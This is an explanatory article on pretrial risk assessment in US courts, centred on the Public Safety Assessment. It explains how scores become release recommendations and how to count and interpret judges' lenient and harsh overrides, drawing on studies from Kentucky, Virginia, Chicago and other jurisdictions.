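# When judges depart from a pretrial risk score: how to interpret lenient and harsh overrides

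## What a pretrial risk score recommends, and the two ways a judge can depart from it

Soon after police in the United States arrest and jail someone, a judge decides whether that person will wait for trial at home or in a cell. The law still presumes the person innocent, and the wait can last for months. In many courts, the judge now sees a pretrial risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ends. Researchers call those two events pretrial misconduct. The score is computed from recorded facts such as age and criminal history. It often comes with a recommendation to release or detain the defendant, and the judge is free to depart from that recommendation.

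Pretrial risk scores are common. Kentucky has used one since 1976, and *The Statutory Framework of Pretrial Release* (Widgery, 2020) counted about two dozen tools in use across the states.

### The first bail hearing

Judges, a term that here includes magistrates and hearing officers, usually make the decision in minutes. Smith (2026), in *Requiring Written Bail Determinations*, describes what a federal court found in Harris County, Texas, in 2017. Up to forty-five arrested people went before a hearing officer by video link, one after another, for one to two minutes each, and almost never with a lawyer. Stemen and Griffin, in *Some Observations*, timed hearings in four Illinois counties at four to six minutes in 2022. After the state abolished cash bail in September 2023, the median stayed between four and seven minutes, but hearings in which the prosecutor asked for detention had a median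 of ten to thirty minutes, depending on the county.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, then announced the decision in a hearing that lasted under five minutes. The report contained the risk score and most of what the judge knew about the defendant, which makes the city unusually well suited to studying why judges depart from a score.

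The judge has four main options, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Release Decisions*. She can release the defendant on a promise to return (release on recognizance). She can attach conditions, such as regular contact with a supervising officer. She can set money bail, a sum the defendant must post before leaving jail. Or she can detain the defendant without bail.

Money bail can lead to either release or detention, because a defendant who cannot pay stays in jail. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes how police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested Keith White in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not raise, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. In some states, a judge who wants to detain a defendant has few means other than bail. By Widgery's count, 19 state constitutions entitle everyone not accused of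 a capital crime to have a court set conditions of release. Angelova and colleagues count defendants who paid bail as released and those who did not as detained.

The law usually lets the judge weigh two risks: that the defendant will miss court and that the defendant will endanger the public. The federal Bail Reform Act of 1966 concerned appearance in court, and Congress added danger to other people in 1984. Most states now allow judges to consider both, according to NCSC, which also holds that judges should presume release and that any conditions should be the least restrictive that suffice. Other motives can be unlawful. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, a judge may not detain defendants for refusing to admit guilt, and may consider facts about them only so far as they bear on the risk of misconduct.

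### From nine facts to a score

The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is among the best-known of these tools. Its publisher, an initiative called Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, documents it openly, so an outsider can follow each step. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* lists nine factors:

- the defendant's age at arrest
- whether the current offence is violent
- whether another charge was pending at the time of the arrest
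- any earlier misdemeanour conviction
- any earlier felony conviction
- any earlier conviction for violence
- failures to appear in court in the past two years
- failures to appear before that
- any earlier sentence to incarceration

Three separate predictions use different subsets of these facts. The estimate of failure to appear (FTA) uses four factors, the estimate of a new criminal arrest (NCA) uses seven, and the estimate of a new violent arrest uses five. A pending charge counts towards all three. Age counts towards the estimate of a new arrest but not towards FTA.

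Each factor carries points according to how strongly it is associated with the outcome. Totals range from 0 to 7 for failure to appear, 0 to 13 for a new arrest and 0 to 7 for a new violent arrest (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix*, 2024). A conversion table turns each total into a scale from 1 to 6, where 1 is the lowest risk. Judges see the first two scales as numbers, but they see the third only as a "violence flag", which is present at 4 or above. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022), courts may not merge the three results into one.

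A score describes a group. In an Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research leaflet that Fresno County, California, distributes, an FTA score of 1 corresponds to an 89% success rate and an NCA score of 2 to an 85% rate. About fifteen in a hundred people with that NCA score are arrested again, and the score cannot identify which ones. Rates also vary by place, and a court that has just adopted the tool does not know its own rates until it has collected data.

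The nine factors leave out much that a judge might care about, including the defendant's job, housing and health and the strength of the evidence. They take account of the current charge only by whether it is violent. A person with no record who is charged with a first-degree violent offence will therefore score very low. The publisher, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, points this out in its *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*.

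### From a score to a recommendation

A court using the PSA needs a release conditions matrix to turn scores into a recommendation, because a score alone doesn't include one. Local officials write this matrix, a grid with the six FTA scores along one side and the six NCA scores along the other. Each cell contains a recommended level of release. Someone with low scores on both scales might go home with text-message reminders of court dates, while someone with higher scores might also have to report to an officer every two weeks.

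A recommendation to detain also requires a cutoff, the level of risk above which the rules call for jail, and no one can derive that level from data. A validation study can establish that 35% of a group will miss court or be arrested again, but whether that justifies jailing the whole group depends on how one weighs the liberty of the other 65%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, therefore call the choice of cutoff normative rather than empirical.

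The same scores from the same tool can lead to different recommendations in different places. For a defendant who scores 5 on both scales, New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) recommends release with contact every other week and either electronic monitoring or home detention. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* puts this defendant in the top risk level and recommends a detention hearing. A judge who releases this defendant under New Jersey's conditions follows the matrix there but, on a natural reading, would depart from the recommendation in New Orleans.

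Kentucky used risk scores before it attached recommendations to them. Its March 2011 scoring form ran from 0 to 24 points, with "moderate" scores ending at 13 and "high" scores starting at 14. That June, according to McKay, the legislature recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores, and made no recommendation for those with high scores. Bail decisions then changed for defendants who scored just below 14, although the form stayed the same. Albright concludes from this, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, that a recommendation influences judges independently of the prediction behind it.

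Some recommendations hardly depend on the score. New Jersey's rules direct staff to check the charge before they use the matrix. A charge of unlawful possession of a machine gun leads to "No Release Recommended" even for a defendant with the lowest possible scores. A score of 6 on either scale normally leads to that recommendation too, but if the charge is too minor for the law to permit detention, the recommendation is release with monitoring. A judge who releases the low-scoring defendant charged with machine gun possession departs from the recommendation without disagreeing with the score. Anyone reviewing a departure in such a system therefore has to find out which rule produced the recommendation.

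*Promoting Success*, from the PSA's publisher, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, advises that the matrix should never include detention, because eligibility for detention is a legal question that needs its own hearing. The publisher also prefers to call the matrix's contents "presumptive" conditions, a starting point for the judge, rather than "recommendations". Courts that take this advice may still record recommendations to detain from another source. In the south-eastern county that Bechtel and colleagues studied, the matrix had no detention cell, but the pretrial services officer, who prepares the assessment for the court, could recommend detention herself. A judge who released a defendant despite that recommendation was overruling the officer's opinion.

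### Lenient and harsh overrides

Once a court has both a recommendation and a decision, and once each comes down to release or detention, four combinations are possible.

| | Judge releases | Judge detains |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation: release** | Agreement | Harsh override |
| **Recommendation: detain** | Lenient override | Agreement |

A judge makes a lenient override by releasing a defendant recommended for detention, and a harsh override by detaining one recommended for release. The terms come from Angelova and colleagues, who studied a city that used a locally built tool instead of the PSA. Like the PSA, that tool produced FTA and NCA scores from 1 to 6, and an NCA score of 6 led to a recommendation to detain regardless of the FTA score. The rate of each kind of override depends heavily on the denominator used.

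Studies use "override" differently, which can easily mislead a reader comparing them. Bechtel and colleagues reserve the term for decisions more restrictive than the recommendation and call milder ones "underrides", so an override rate by their definition excludes lenient departures. They also apply both terms to levels of supervision, so a judge who adds an ankle monitor to the recommended conditions has overridden the recommendation even if the defendant goes home. In the mid-Atlantic city, the pretrial services officer could propose an override before the judge saw the case. Officers did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always toward detention.

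### Error, discretion and bias

Angelova and colleagues describe the decision in a way that shows how a judge can depart from the recommendation. X denotes the recorded facts about a defendant, a(X) the risk score, and s the designers' cutoff. The recommendation is to release the defendant whenever a(X) ≤ s. The judge forms her own estimate of the risk, h, from the same facts, the score, and whatever else she sees. She releases the defendant whenever h ≤ τ, where τ is the cutoff she acts on, even if she has never expressed it as a number. She may override the recommendation because τ differs from s, because h ranks defendants differently from a(X), or for both reasons.

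A judge often ranks defendants differently from the score because of private information, meaning facts that the judge sees and the score does not use. These facts may or may not be useful. For example, a note that the defendant has threatened a witness and the look of the defendant's face are both private information.

An override is an *error* when the judge predicts misconduct less accurately than the score did, measured against the aims the law sets. It is *discretion* when it rests on a lawful difference in tolerance of risk, or on relevant information that the score lacks. It is *bias* when the judge overrides the score more readily for one group than for another at the same risk of misconduct. These categories can overlap, since a judge who overestimates the danger from one racial group is both mistaken and biased.

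Police have arrested Dale, an invented defendant aged thirty, for shoplifting. He has one old misdemeanour conviction and missed a court date last year. Suppose that 30% of people with his scores miss court or are arrested again. The court's rules recommend detention only above 40%, so the recommendation is release. The judge detains him, which is a harsh override.

She may have detained Dale because he gave an out-of-state address, which she takes as a strong sign that he will run. If such addresses predict very little in her court, the override is an error. Or she may accept the 30% estimate and detain everyone above 25%, which is discretion if the law leaves her that choice. It is also discretion if she detains him because of a note in the file that he told the arresting officer he would be gone by the weekend. But if Dale is Black, and she detains Black defendants above 25% and white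 defendants only above 40%, the override is bias, even if her estimate of his risk is exactly right.

Whatever the judge's reason for a harsh override, the court's database will show only that the recommendation was release and the decision was detention. Lenient overrides are just as ambiguous. A judge who releases a man with a score of 6 may have been swayed by his good suit, may know that his sister will drive him to court, or may be more patient with white defendants than with others. The direction of an override alone does not show that a harsh one is prejudiced or prudent, or that a lenient one is merciful or reckless.

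The outcome of a single case also shows little about whether a judge made an error. If the judge had released Dale and he had then missed court, that would not make her decision an error, because three in ten defendants like him do. Error depends on how well a judge's predictions hold up over many defendants, but only the defendants she releases can provide evidence of it. If they miss court or are arrested again, that can reveal a mistaken release. Mistaken detentions stay hidden because nobody can observe what a person in jail would have done if released.

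## Counting lenient and harsh overrides correctly

A county's judges can look lenient or harsh depending on how a researcher counts overrides in the same court files. Bechtel and colleagues published enough of their numbers from a south-eastern county for a reader to redo the count several ways. Their sample covers 8,486 people from 2017 and 2018 who had a PSA score, a recommendation from a pretrial services officer and a judge's decision.

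### The denominator

| | Judge released | Judge detained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Officer recommended release** | 1,515 | 352 | 1,867 |
| **Officer recommended detention** | 3,635 | 2,984 | 6,619 |
| **Total** | 5,150 | 3,336 | 8,486 |

Officers recommended detention for 6,619 people, and judges released 3,635 of them, a lenient override rate of 55%. They recommended release for 1,867, and judges detained 352 of those, a harsh override rate of 19%. Dividing by all 8,486 cases instead gives 43% and 4%, which makes lenient overrides look ten times as common as harsh ones rather than about three times.

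Both pairs are arithmetically correct, but only the first describes how judges respond to a recommendation. Officers recommended release for 22% of the sample, so harsh overrides could not have exceeded 22% of all cases even if judges had jailed everyone in that group. The 4% therefore depends on the officers' recommendations as well as the judges' decisions. Dividing by all cases is still useful to a jail administrator who wants to know how many inmates are there because of harsh overrides. Angelova and colleagues divide by the cases with each recommendation, which gives rates of 54% lenient and 12% harsh in the mid-Atlantic city they studied.

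We can also calculate lenient overrides as a share of the people whom judges released. Officers had recommended detention for 71% of that group. A newspaper could accurately report this as "seven in ten freed against advice", which sounds alarming but describes the same 3,635 people.

Some studies publish only a concurrence rate, the share of cases in which the judge's decision matched the recommendation. Here the rate was 53%, which doesn't show that more than nine in ten of the departures were lenient.

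### Whose recommendation it was

The county's judges look very forgiving on these figures partly because officers often recommended detention for people with low scores. The county's matrix had no detention cell, so all 6,619 recommendations to detain came from officers. They recommended detention for 53% of the people with the lowest possible score for a new arrest (an NCA score of 1), and judges detained 14% of that group. Among people with the highest score, officers recommended detention for 92% and judges detained 71%.

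In many of the lenient overrides, therefore, a judge released a low-scoring person over an officer's objection. It would be wrong to say that such a judge ignored the score. Bechtel and colleagues conclude that the judges were softening restrictive recommendations, and their regressions support this. With each additional point on the NCA scale, the odds of a harsh override rose by 64% and the odds of a lenient one fell by about a quarter. A violence flag roughly halved the odds of a lenient override.

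The published counts can also show how much the numbers of lenient and harsh overrides depend on the choice of recommendation. Suppose the county had used a simple rule that recommended detention at or above some NCA score. The county had no such rule, and a real one would also have used the FTA score.

| Source of the recommendation | Lenient overrides | Harsh overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Officers (actual) | 3,635 of 6,619 (55%) | 352 of 1,867 (19%) |
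| Detain at NCA 4 or above (invented) | 1,547 of 3,795 (41%) | 1,088 of 4,691 (23%) |
| Detain at NCA 5 or above (invented) | 695 of 2,035 (34%) | 1,996 of 6,451 (31%) |

The judges' decisions are identical in all three rows. Under the last rule, harsh overrides outnumber lenient ones by almost three to one. If the matrix itself is the standard, there were no lenient overrides, and all 3,336 detentions were harsh overrides. That reading is too strict, since the tool's publisher reserves detention for a separate hearing. Still, whether this county's judges count as lenient depends on the standard they are compared with.

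Bechtel and colleagues also followed the people whom judges released. Police arrested 17.1% of those released against the officer's recommendation, compared with 7.1% of those whom both officer and judge wanted to release. The first group also missed court somewhat more often (5.7% against 3.4%), although that gap could be due to chance. So the officers were, on average, recommending detention for riskier people. But once the researchers adjusted for PSA scores, age, sex and race, the difference in new arrests was no longer statistically significant. Much of what the officers knew about risk seems to have been covered by those factors, though a sample of this size could miss a modest real difference.

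These outcomes cover only 1,575 people, fewer than a third of those released, because about half of the cases in the sample were still open. A case that closes quickly also leaves less time for an arrest or a missed hearing, so the rates for everyone released may well be higher. There are no outcomes for the 352 harsh overrides.

### How officers override a score before the judge sees it

An officer's influence can be harder to see elsewhere than in the south-eastern county, where the data at least identify the recommendation as the officer's. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions. All of Virginia's pretrial agencies use the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI). An officer interviews the defendant in jail, adds up points and converts the total into a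 risk level. The officer then looks up that level and the type of charge in a grid, which gives a recommendation to release or detain.

An officer who disagrees with the result can enter a different staff recommendation and justify it in a short paragraph. Under state guidelines, officers should do this for no more than 15% of recommendations. These formal overrides are recorded in the case management system, so a researcher with access to it can count them.

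Officers told Riley about other methods that are much harder to count. They can write about "aggravating" or "mitigating" circumstances in the report without formally changing the recommendation, which avoids the 15% limit. They can also change what goes into the score. The VPRAI gives points for unemployment and for a history of drug abuse, and both leave room for interpretation. One officer counted anyone who worked 20 hours a week as employed, while a colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. Another officer described changing these two answers when a defendant was on the edge between recommendations, to see whether the result changed, and sometimes keeping the new answers. The score and recommendation then match in the database.

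A tool that doesn't use an interview removes some of these routes. Kentucky calculates PSA scores in state-run call centres, which makes the scores more uniform. But its officers also write reports on a defendant's finances, past conduct and drug history, and Riley argues that these reports give them plenty of room to persuade a judge. The PSA's inputs can also vary. The manager of a rural pretrial agency in another state said that counties there interpreted the same risk factors differently, partly because nobody had settled which local crimes count as violent.

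The officers' reasons affect how to interpret a judge's override. Some recommended detention for homeless heroin users because they feared an overdose, a danger that the score does not measure. Others worried about blame. One officer said they always recommended against bond in rape cases, so that a later crime could not "come back on" the agency, and added, "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me." Each time a judge releases a defendant whom an officer recommended detaining, the count of lenient overrides goes up, even if the score's own recommendation was release.

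Suppose an officer recommends detaining Dale, the invented shoplifter whom the score recommends releasing, because she dislikes his out-of-state address. If the judge releases him, the decision counts as a lenient override in a study that uses the officer's recommendation and as agreement in a study that uses the score's. If the judge detains him, the decision counts as agreement in the first study and as a harsh override in the second. A court that wants to learn from its overrides has to store both recommendations.

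Defendants reported as declining the interview get no score, so judges have no recommendation to override and these defendants are left out of any override rate. Officers in one Virginia jurisdiction suspected that jail staff falsely reported defendants as declining to avoid having to arrange the interview. A public defender told Riley that a note about non-cooperation then counts against the client.

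Riley's interviews show that these practices exist, but not how common they are. She did not draw a random sample, and one of her interviewees believed that officers should never override the tool. The mid-Atlantic city's 8% gives only a rough idea of scale.

### What counts as detention

Copp, Blomberg and colleagues (2022), in *Pretrial risk assessment instruments in practice*, also studied a large south-eastern county, one that had adopted the VPRAI. According to Bechtel and colleagues' summary, judges there followed the recommendation in less than half of cases, not far from the 53% in Bechtel's own county, but the departures went in the opposite direction. Copp and colleagues found that judges frequently chose something more punitive than the tool recommended, often with a financial condition, and particularly for Black and Latino defendants. After the county adopted the tool, there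 was little sign of shorter detention or more release without financial conditions.

The judges in the two counties may have differed. But the officers' recommendations in Bechtel's county were so restrictive that judges had little room to be harsher, and the two studies also counted different things. Bechtel and colleagues recorded whether the judge decided to release or detain, while Copp and colleagues also looked at the terms of release. If the tool recommends release without payment and the judge sets bail of $500, that is a harsh override by Copp's measure, even if the defendant pays the same afternoon. Bechtel's measure would count the same decision as agreement with the recommendation.

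Copp and colleagues also linked judges' use of discretion to higher rates of pretrial failure. This doesn't establish that the departures were errors, because judges may have set tougher terms for people who really were riskier. Those people would have failed more often under any terms.

Albright studied a Kentucky recommendation to set no money bail, so a harsh override there means setting bail, whether or not the defendant can pay it. Other definitions can give much lower override rates. Suppose a court's rules recommend release for 100 people. The judge releases 70 without bail, orders 8 held with no chance of bail, and sets bail for the other 22. Of those 22, 12 pay within three days, 5 pay later and 5 never pay. The harsh override rate is 30% if setting bail counts as an override, 18% if only people still in jail after three days count, and 13% if only people jailed until their case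 ends count.

Which figure to use depends on the question. Someone studying how a judge thinks will care about what she ordered, although a judge who sets bail at $7,500 for a man with no money may know that he will stay in jail. Researchers studying misconduct need to know who left jail, because only those people can miss court.

Conditions short of jail can also lead to miscounted overrides. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment* reports that, in violent felony cases where the assessment recommended release on recognizance, judges followed the recommendation for 26% of Black, 32% of Hispanic and 43% of white defendants. They set bail or ordered jail for 44%, 39% and 29%, respectively. Around three in ten defendants in each group got neither release on recognizance nor bail or jail, so counting every departure from the recommendation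 as a detention would overstate detention considerably.

Electronic monitoring is perhaps the hardest condition to classify. Someone with an ankle monitor is out of jail and can miss court or be arrested, so most studies of misconduct count monitoring as release. But it can also confine a person to the home for most of the week. Whether to count it with detention became important in Chicago in 2026.

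### Which defendants reach the count

In July 2026, WTTW News' *Cook County Judges Often Detain Pretrial Defendants Deemed a Low Risk* reported that Chicago judges had jailed or electronically monitored 80.4% of the people with low PSA scores whom volunteers had watched in court. The figure comes from *Changing Landscapes* (Segal, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Illinois Network for Pretrial Justice, which campaigned for the state's abolition of cash bail. More than 50 volunteers recorded 167 weekday afternoon hearings at the Leighton Criminal Courthouse in May and June 2025.

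Segal and colleagues called a score low if the defendant had an FTA score of 1 and an NCA score of 1 or 2, as about 30% of the people in the hearings did. Judges jailed 58.7% of this group and put another 21.7% on electronic monitoring, which together make the 80.4%. Only the 58.7% would count as harsh overrides under the definition used here. The group was also small. The percentages fit a total of 46 people, so jailing five more or five fewer would have changed the jail rate by about eleven points.

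The greater difficulty is that the volunteers saw only people who had detention hearings. Since September 2023, Illinois judges have been able to hold a detention hearing only if the charge is on a list of eligible offences and a prosecutor files a petition to detain. In 2025, about 55% of Cook County's criminal cases involved no eligible charge. The volunteers never saw the low-scoring people in those cases, or those for whom the prosecutor did not ask for detention.

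Suppose 1,000 people with low scores come through a court in a year, prosecutors petition to detain 100 of them, and judges jail 59. The harsh override rate is 59% of the hearings but only about 6% of all the people with low scores. These numbers are invented, and Segal and colleagues acknowledge that their observations cannot show how often prosecutors petition. But real figures suggest the gap is large. Judges ordered detention in 73.8% of the hearings that the volunteers watched. Prison Legal News, summarising a study of the law's first year in Illinois, reports that only 9% of all defendants were in detention after their initial hearing.

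Prosecutors' selection also changes which low-scoring people the judge sees. Two-thirds of the hearings concerned illegal gun possession. The PSA doesn't count a gun unless the charge is violent, and the county's chief prosecutor, Eileen O'Neill Burke, requires her staff to seek detention for certain gun charges. Most of the low-scoring people in these hearings therefore seem to have had short records and a charge that prosecutors treat as dangerous. A judge who jailed them may have been reacting to the charge, as the volunteers believed, and could have been willing to release other people with the same scores.

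Selection can also distort comparisons between counties. According to Prison Legal News, prosecutors petitioned in 15% to 95% of eligible cases, depending on the county. Prosecutors who petition rarely presumably pick their strongest cases, and judges will grant most of those petitions. As a result, two counties whose judges apply the same standard could publish very different override rates.

The volunteers' figures are still useful. Pairs of observers agreed more than 90% of the time on every question. The court's own data show that judges granted 69% of petitions in felony cases without domestic violence, close to what the volunteers saw. The figures support a narrower conclusion than the headline: when prosecutors asked to detain someone with a low score, judges agreed more often than not. They also cast some doubt on Segal and colleagues' suggestion that judges do not appear to consider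 the score, since judges jailed 59% of the low scorers and 74% of everyone in the hearings. Other differences between the groups might explain that gap.

The office of Chief Judge Charles Beach told WTTW News that it was "misleading" to treat the 73.8% as evidence about whether judges apply the law consistently, because "there is no mandated number or quota for detentions or release." It said judges and prosecutors were using their discretion to address specific risks to public safety. The prosecutor's office said it seeks detention whenever a dangerous offender poses a risk to the public. The court is right that an overall detention rate cannot show whether judges are misapplying the law. But it addressed only the 73.8% and did not explain the treatment of people with low scores.

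Better data could settle much of this. Segal and colleagues want the chief judge to publish each case with the judge's name, the charges, the PSA scores and the result. If the data also showed whether prosecutors had petitioned, anyone could calculate the rate among hearings and among all defendants with low scores. An earlier project by the Civic Federation (2022) had a broader base because it took place before the new law made detention depend on a petition. Its observers recorded both the recommendation and the judge's order at 1,052 felony bond hearings in Cook County.

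### How rates change over time and between judges

An override rate can also go out of date quickly. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied a large Texas county that introduced risk assessment overnight. They compared people booked into jail just before the change with people booked just after it. The two groups should be alike in most other ways, so a sudden change in how judges treated them can be attributed to the new policy. Release on bond without payment rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted beyond two months.

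Sloan and colleagues measured releases and detentions, not overrides. But if the tool kept recommending release for similar people while judges returned to their old habits, harsh overrides must have become more common after the first weeks. A researcher who audited that court in its first month would have seen judges when they followed the tool most often. Early results can mislead readers in the same way. The study's 2018 abstract reported the gains without mentioning that they faded.

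Something similar may happen at sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that risk scores influenced judges' felony sentences, but that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

In Illinois, the drift may have come partly from prosecutors. Volunteers who watched Chicago hearings in late 2023, just after the law changed, generally praised the individual attention that judges gave each case. Burke took office in December 2024 and brought in her rules on when to seek detention. Volunteers who watched hearings in 2025 thought that detention had become the default. *Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA* (Olson, Stemen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the state's jail populations fell most sharply in the law's first few months and later rebounded. Jail populations also depend on how many people police arrest and how long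 cases take, so they are weak evidence about overrides. The rebound is still a reason not to rely on figures from a law's first months.

A court-wide average can hide as much variation between judges as between years. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) looked only at cases with a recommendation to release. Fifteen per cent of judges followed it less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. A judge's area, age and previous occupation helped predict who followed it, but the researchers could not explain half of the variation with anything they could observe about the judge.

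### What a published override rate must state

- **Recommendation:** whether it came from the score's own rules or from an officer, and how often officers changed it.
- **Detention:** how the count treats unpaid bail and electronic monitoring, and how long after arrest the researchers checked who was in jail.
- **Denominator:** the number of cases with each recommendation, with lenient and harsh overrides counted separately.
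- **Selection:** which defendants could enter the count, including any that depended on a prosecutor's request, and how many had no score.
- **Period:** the dates of the decisions and how long the court had been using the tool.
- **Judges:** how many there were and how widely their rates differed.
- **Outcomes, if reported:** which kind of misconduct they cover, and for how many of the people released.

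## Overrides that come from a different cutoff: tolerance of risk and fear of blame

A judge who accepts every estimate from a risk score may still override its recommendations often, because she jails people at a lower or higher level of risk than the designers chose. A different cutoff is the simplest explanation for an override, and it leaves a pattern in court records that a reviewer can check for before looking into error or bias.

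### Where a cutoff comes from

If a judge releases a defendant, he may commit misconduct, with probability p. The expected cost of releasing him is therefore p multiplied by the cost of misconduct. If she detains him, the cost of detention is certain. A judge who wants to keep expected costs as low as possible releases him when

p × cost of misconduct < cost of detention

Dividing both sides by the cost of misconduct gives her cutoff, the highest risk she will accept:

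cutoff = cost of detention ÷ cost of misconduct

Angelova and colleagues interpret τ, the cutoff each judge acts on, as a preference of this kind. Only the ratio between the two harms matters, so a judge can have a cutoff without assigning an absolute value to either harm.

A judge who considers one instance of misconduct as bad as four detentions has a cutoff of 25%. A colleague who considers it as bad as three has a cutoff of 33%. Suppose they agree that a defendant has a 30% risk of misconduct. The first judge puts the expected harm of release at 0.3 × 4, or 1.2 detentions, so she detains him. The second puts it at 0.3 × 3, or 0.9 detentions, and releases him.

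Dale, the invented shoplifter from earlier, also has a 30% risk. His court's rules recommend detention only above 40%, which implies that misconduct is two and a half times as bad as detention. The first judge would detain him, which is a harsh override, and the second would follow the recommendation.

Under the formula, a judge who detains everyone above a 5% risk treats one missed hearing or new arrest as equal in harm to jailing twenty people. But a single ratio is a simplification, because a missed hearing does less harm than a shooting, and a weekend in jail does less harm than the 83 days Keith White spent there.

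### The pattern that a different cutoff leaves

In a court whose rules recommend detention at scores of 5 and 6, a stricter judge who ranks defendants exactly as the score does might start detaining at 4. She will make harsh overrides but no lenient ones, because she will also detain everyone the rules recommend detaining. Her overrides will all be at a score of 4, just below the designers' cutoff. A more tolerant judge might detain only at 6, and all her overrides will be lenient ones at a score of 5.

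A different cutoff can't explain why a judge makes both lenient and harsh overrides, because no single cutoff can lead her to jail a person with a score of 2 and release a person with a score of 6. The table compares four hypothetical judges, each of whom sees 100 defendants at each score from 1 to 6.

| Judge | Whom she detains | Harsh overrides | Lenient overrides | Decisions that no single cutoff explains |
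|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everyone at 4, 5 and 6 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Everyone at 6 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| C | 20 people at each score from 1 to 4, everyone at 5 and 6 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| D | 10 people at each score from 1 to 4, 60 people at 5 and 60 at 6 | 40 | 80 | 120 |

To fill in the last column, a reviewer tries every possible cutoff on the score's scale, counts the decisions that contradict each one, and keeps the smallest count. The direction of a judge's overrides is not enough to show that she is using a different cutoff. All of Judge C's overrides are harsh, but they are spread evenly over scores 1 to 4. If she were only stricter, with a lower cutoff, they would all be near 4, so she must be ranking people differently from the score.

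Real records are messier than this, and a few unexplained decisions among hundreds may only be clerical mistakes. Scores can also be too coarse for the check. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the six NCA categories condense a point total of up to 30. A judge whose cutoff falls within a category will detain some of the people in it and release others, which may look inconsistent to a reviewer who has only the categories. The reviewer should use the point totals if the court has kept them.

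The check works only on one judge at a time. If a court consists of Judge A and Judge B, its combined record contains both kinds of override, even though each judge follows the score's ranking perfectly. So the mid-Atlantic city's combined rates, 54% lenient and 12% harsh, cannot alone show that any judge there disagreed with the ranking.

Defendants' characteristics are more informative. Angelova and colleagues found that defendants whom judges detained against a recommendation to release had more prior arrests than those released as recommended. Stricter cutoffs could explain that, because people with longer records tend to score closer to the tool's cutoff. But the detained group were also more likely to be homeless, to lack a telephone or to live out of state, none of which the tool uses. Some of that difference may arise because homeless people also tend to have higher scores. The rest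 suggests that judges ranked defendants differently from the tool.

Rates combined across judges can be decisive when they are extreme. In the south-eastern county that Bechtel and colleagues studied, judges detained 14% of people with the lowest NCA score and released 29% of those with the highest. If each judge had only applied her own cutoff to that score, roughly one judge in seven would have had to jail nearly everyone, and more than a quarter would have had to release nearly everyone. The judges were much more likely considering something besides the NCA score.

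### When a consistent judge makes both kinds of override

A judge's cutoff may depend on the charge. She might accept a 40% risk from people accused of shoplifting, whose next offence is likely to be minor, but only a 15% risk from people accused of beating a partner. If the court's cutoff is 30% for everyone, her overrides will all be lenient in the shoplifting cases and all be harsh in the assault cases, even though she accepts every risk estimate.

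A reviewer can test for this by repeating the check for a few broad types of charge. Dividing the cases more finely is risky because some cutoff will fit almost any record once the groups are small enough. Passing the check also doesn't show that a judge is unbiased, because a judge who used a lower cutoff for Black defendants than for white defendants would pass it within each racial group.

Tools with two separate scores create a similar problem. In the mid-Atlantic city, only the NCA score can trigger a recommendation to detain, but the law also tells judges to care about missed hearings. Imagine a rule that recommends detention when the risk of a new arrest is above 30%, and two defendants:

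- The first has a 35% risk of arrest and a 10% risk of missing court.
- The second has a 25% risk of arrest and a 40% risk of missing court.

The rule detains the first defendant and releases the second. A judge who considers both kinds of misconduct equally harmful adds the risks together, which gives 45 for the first defendant and 65 for the second. If her cutoff is 50, she releases the first and detains the second, making one lenient and one harsh override without disputing any of the four estimates.

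Money bail can produce overrides that the judge never intended. A judge might set bail at $2,000 for a low-scoring man, expecting him to pay, and at $50,000 for a high-scoring man, expecting him to stay in jail. If the first man cannot pay the deposit and the second man's family can, the database will show a harsh override and a lenient one. This could happen often in the mid-Atlantic city, where a deposit of 10% usually secured release and judges had initially set money bail for 37% of the people who were released. Angelova and colleagues suspect that some judges there jailed low-risk people and freed high-risk ones by mistake in this way. A reviewer can avoid this problem by repeating the check on cases without money bail.

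A judge's cutoff can also change over time. A judge who becomes stricter halfway through the year may make lenient overrides in the spring and harsh ones in the autumn, so it helps to look at each period separately.

### When a different cutoff is lawful

If a judge passes the check and her overrides do come from a different cutoff, whether they count as discretion depends on how much choice the law gives her. In the mid-Atlantic city, the law directs judges to release the vast majority of defendants while keeping misconduct low. It allows detention when no other conditions could reasonably ensure public safety. These standards don't specify a percentage, so cutoffs of 33% and 40% may both be within the law. A cutoff so low that a judge jailed most defendants would fall outside it.

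The presumption of release makes a low cutoff harder to justify than a high one. Under that presumption, judges should treat detention as a serious harm and release the person when they are unsure. The law therefore favors a lenient override that comes from a high cutoff, but only within limits, since a judge who released everyone would be ignoring the danger to the public.

The people who choose a cutoff can use the same predictions as judges but want a different policy. In 2011, the Kentucky legislature recommended against money bail in 90% of cases, although judges had until then done without it in only 32%. Albright calculates that a recommendation meant to match what judges were already doing would have applied to scores below 4 instead of scores below 14.

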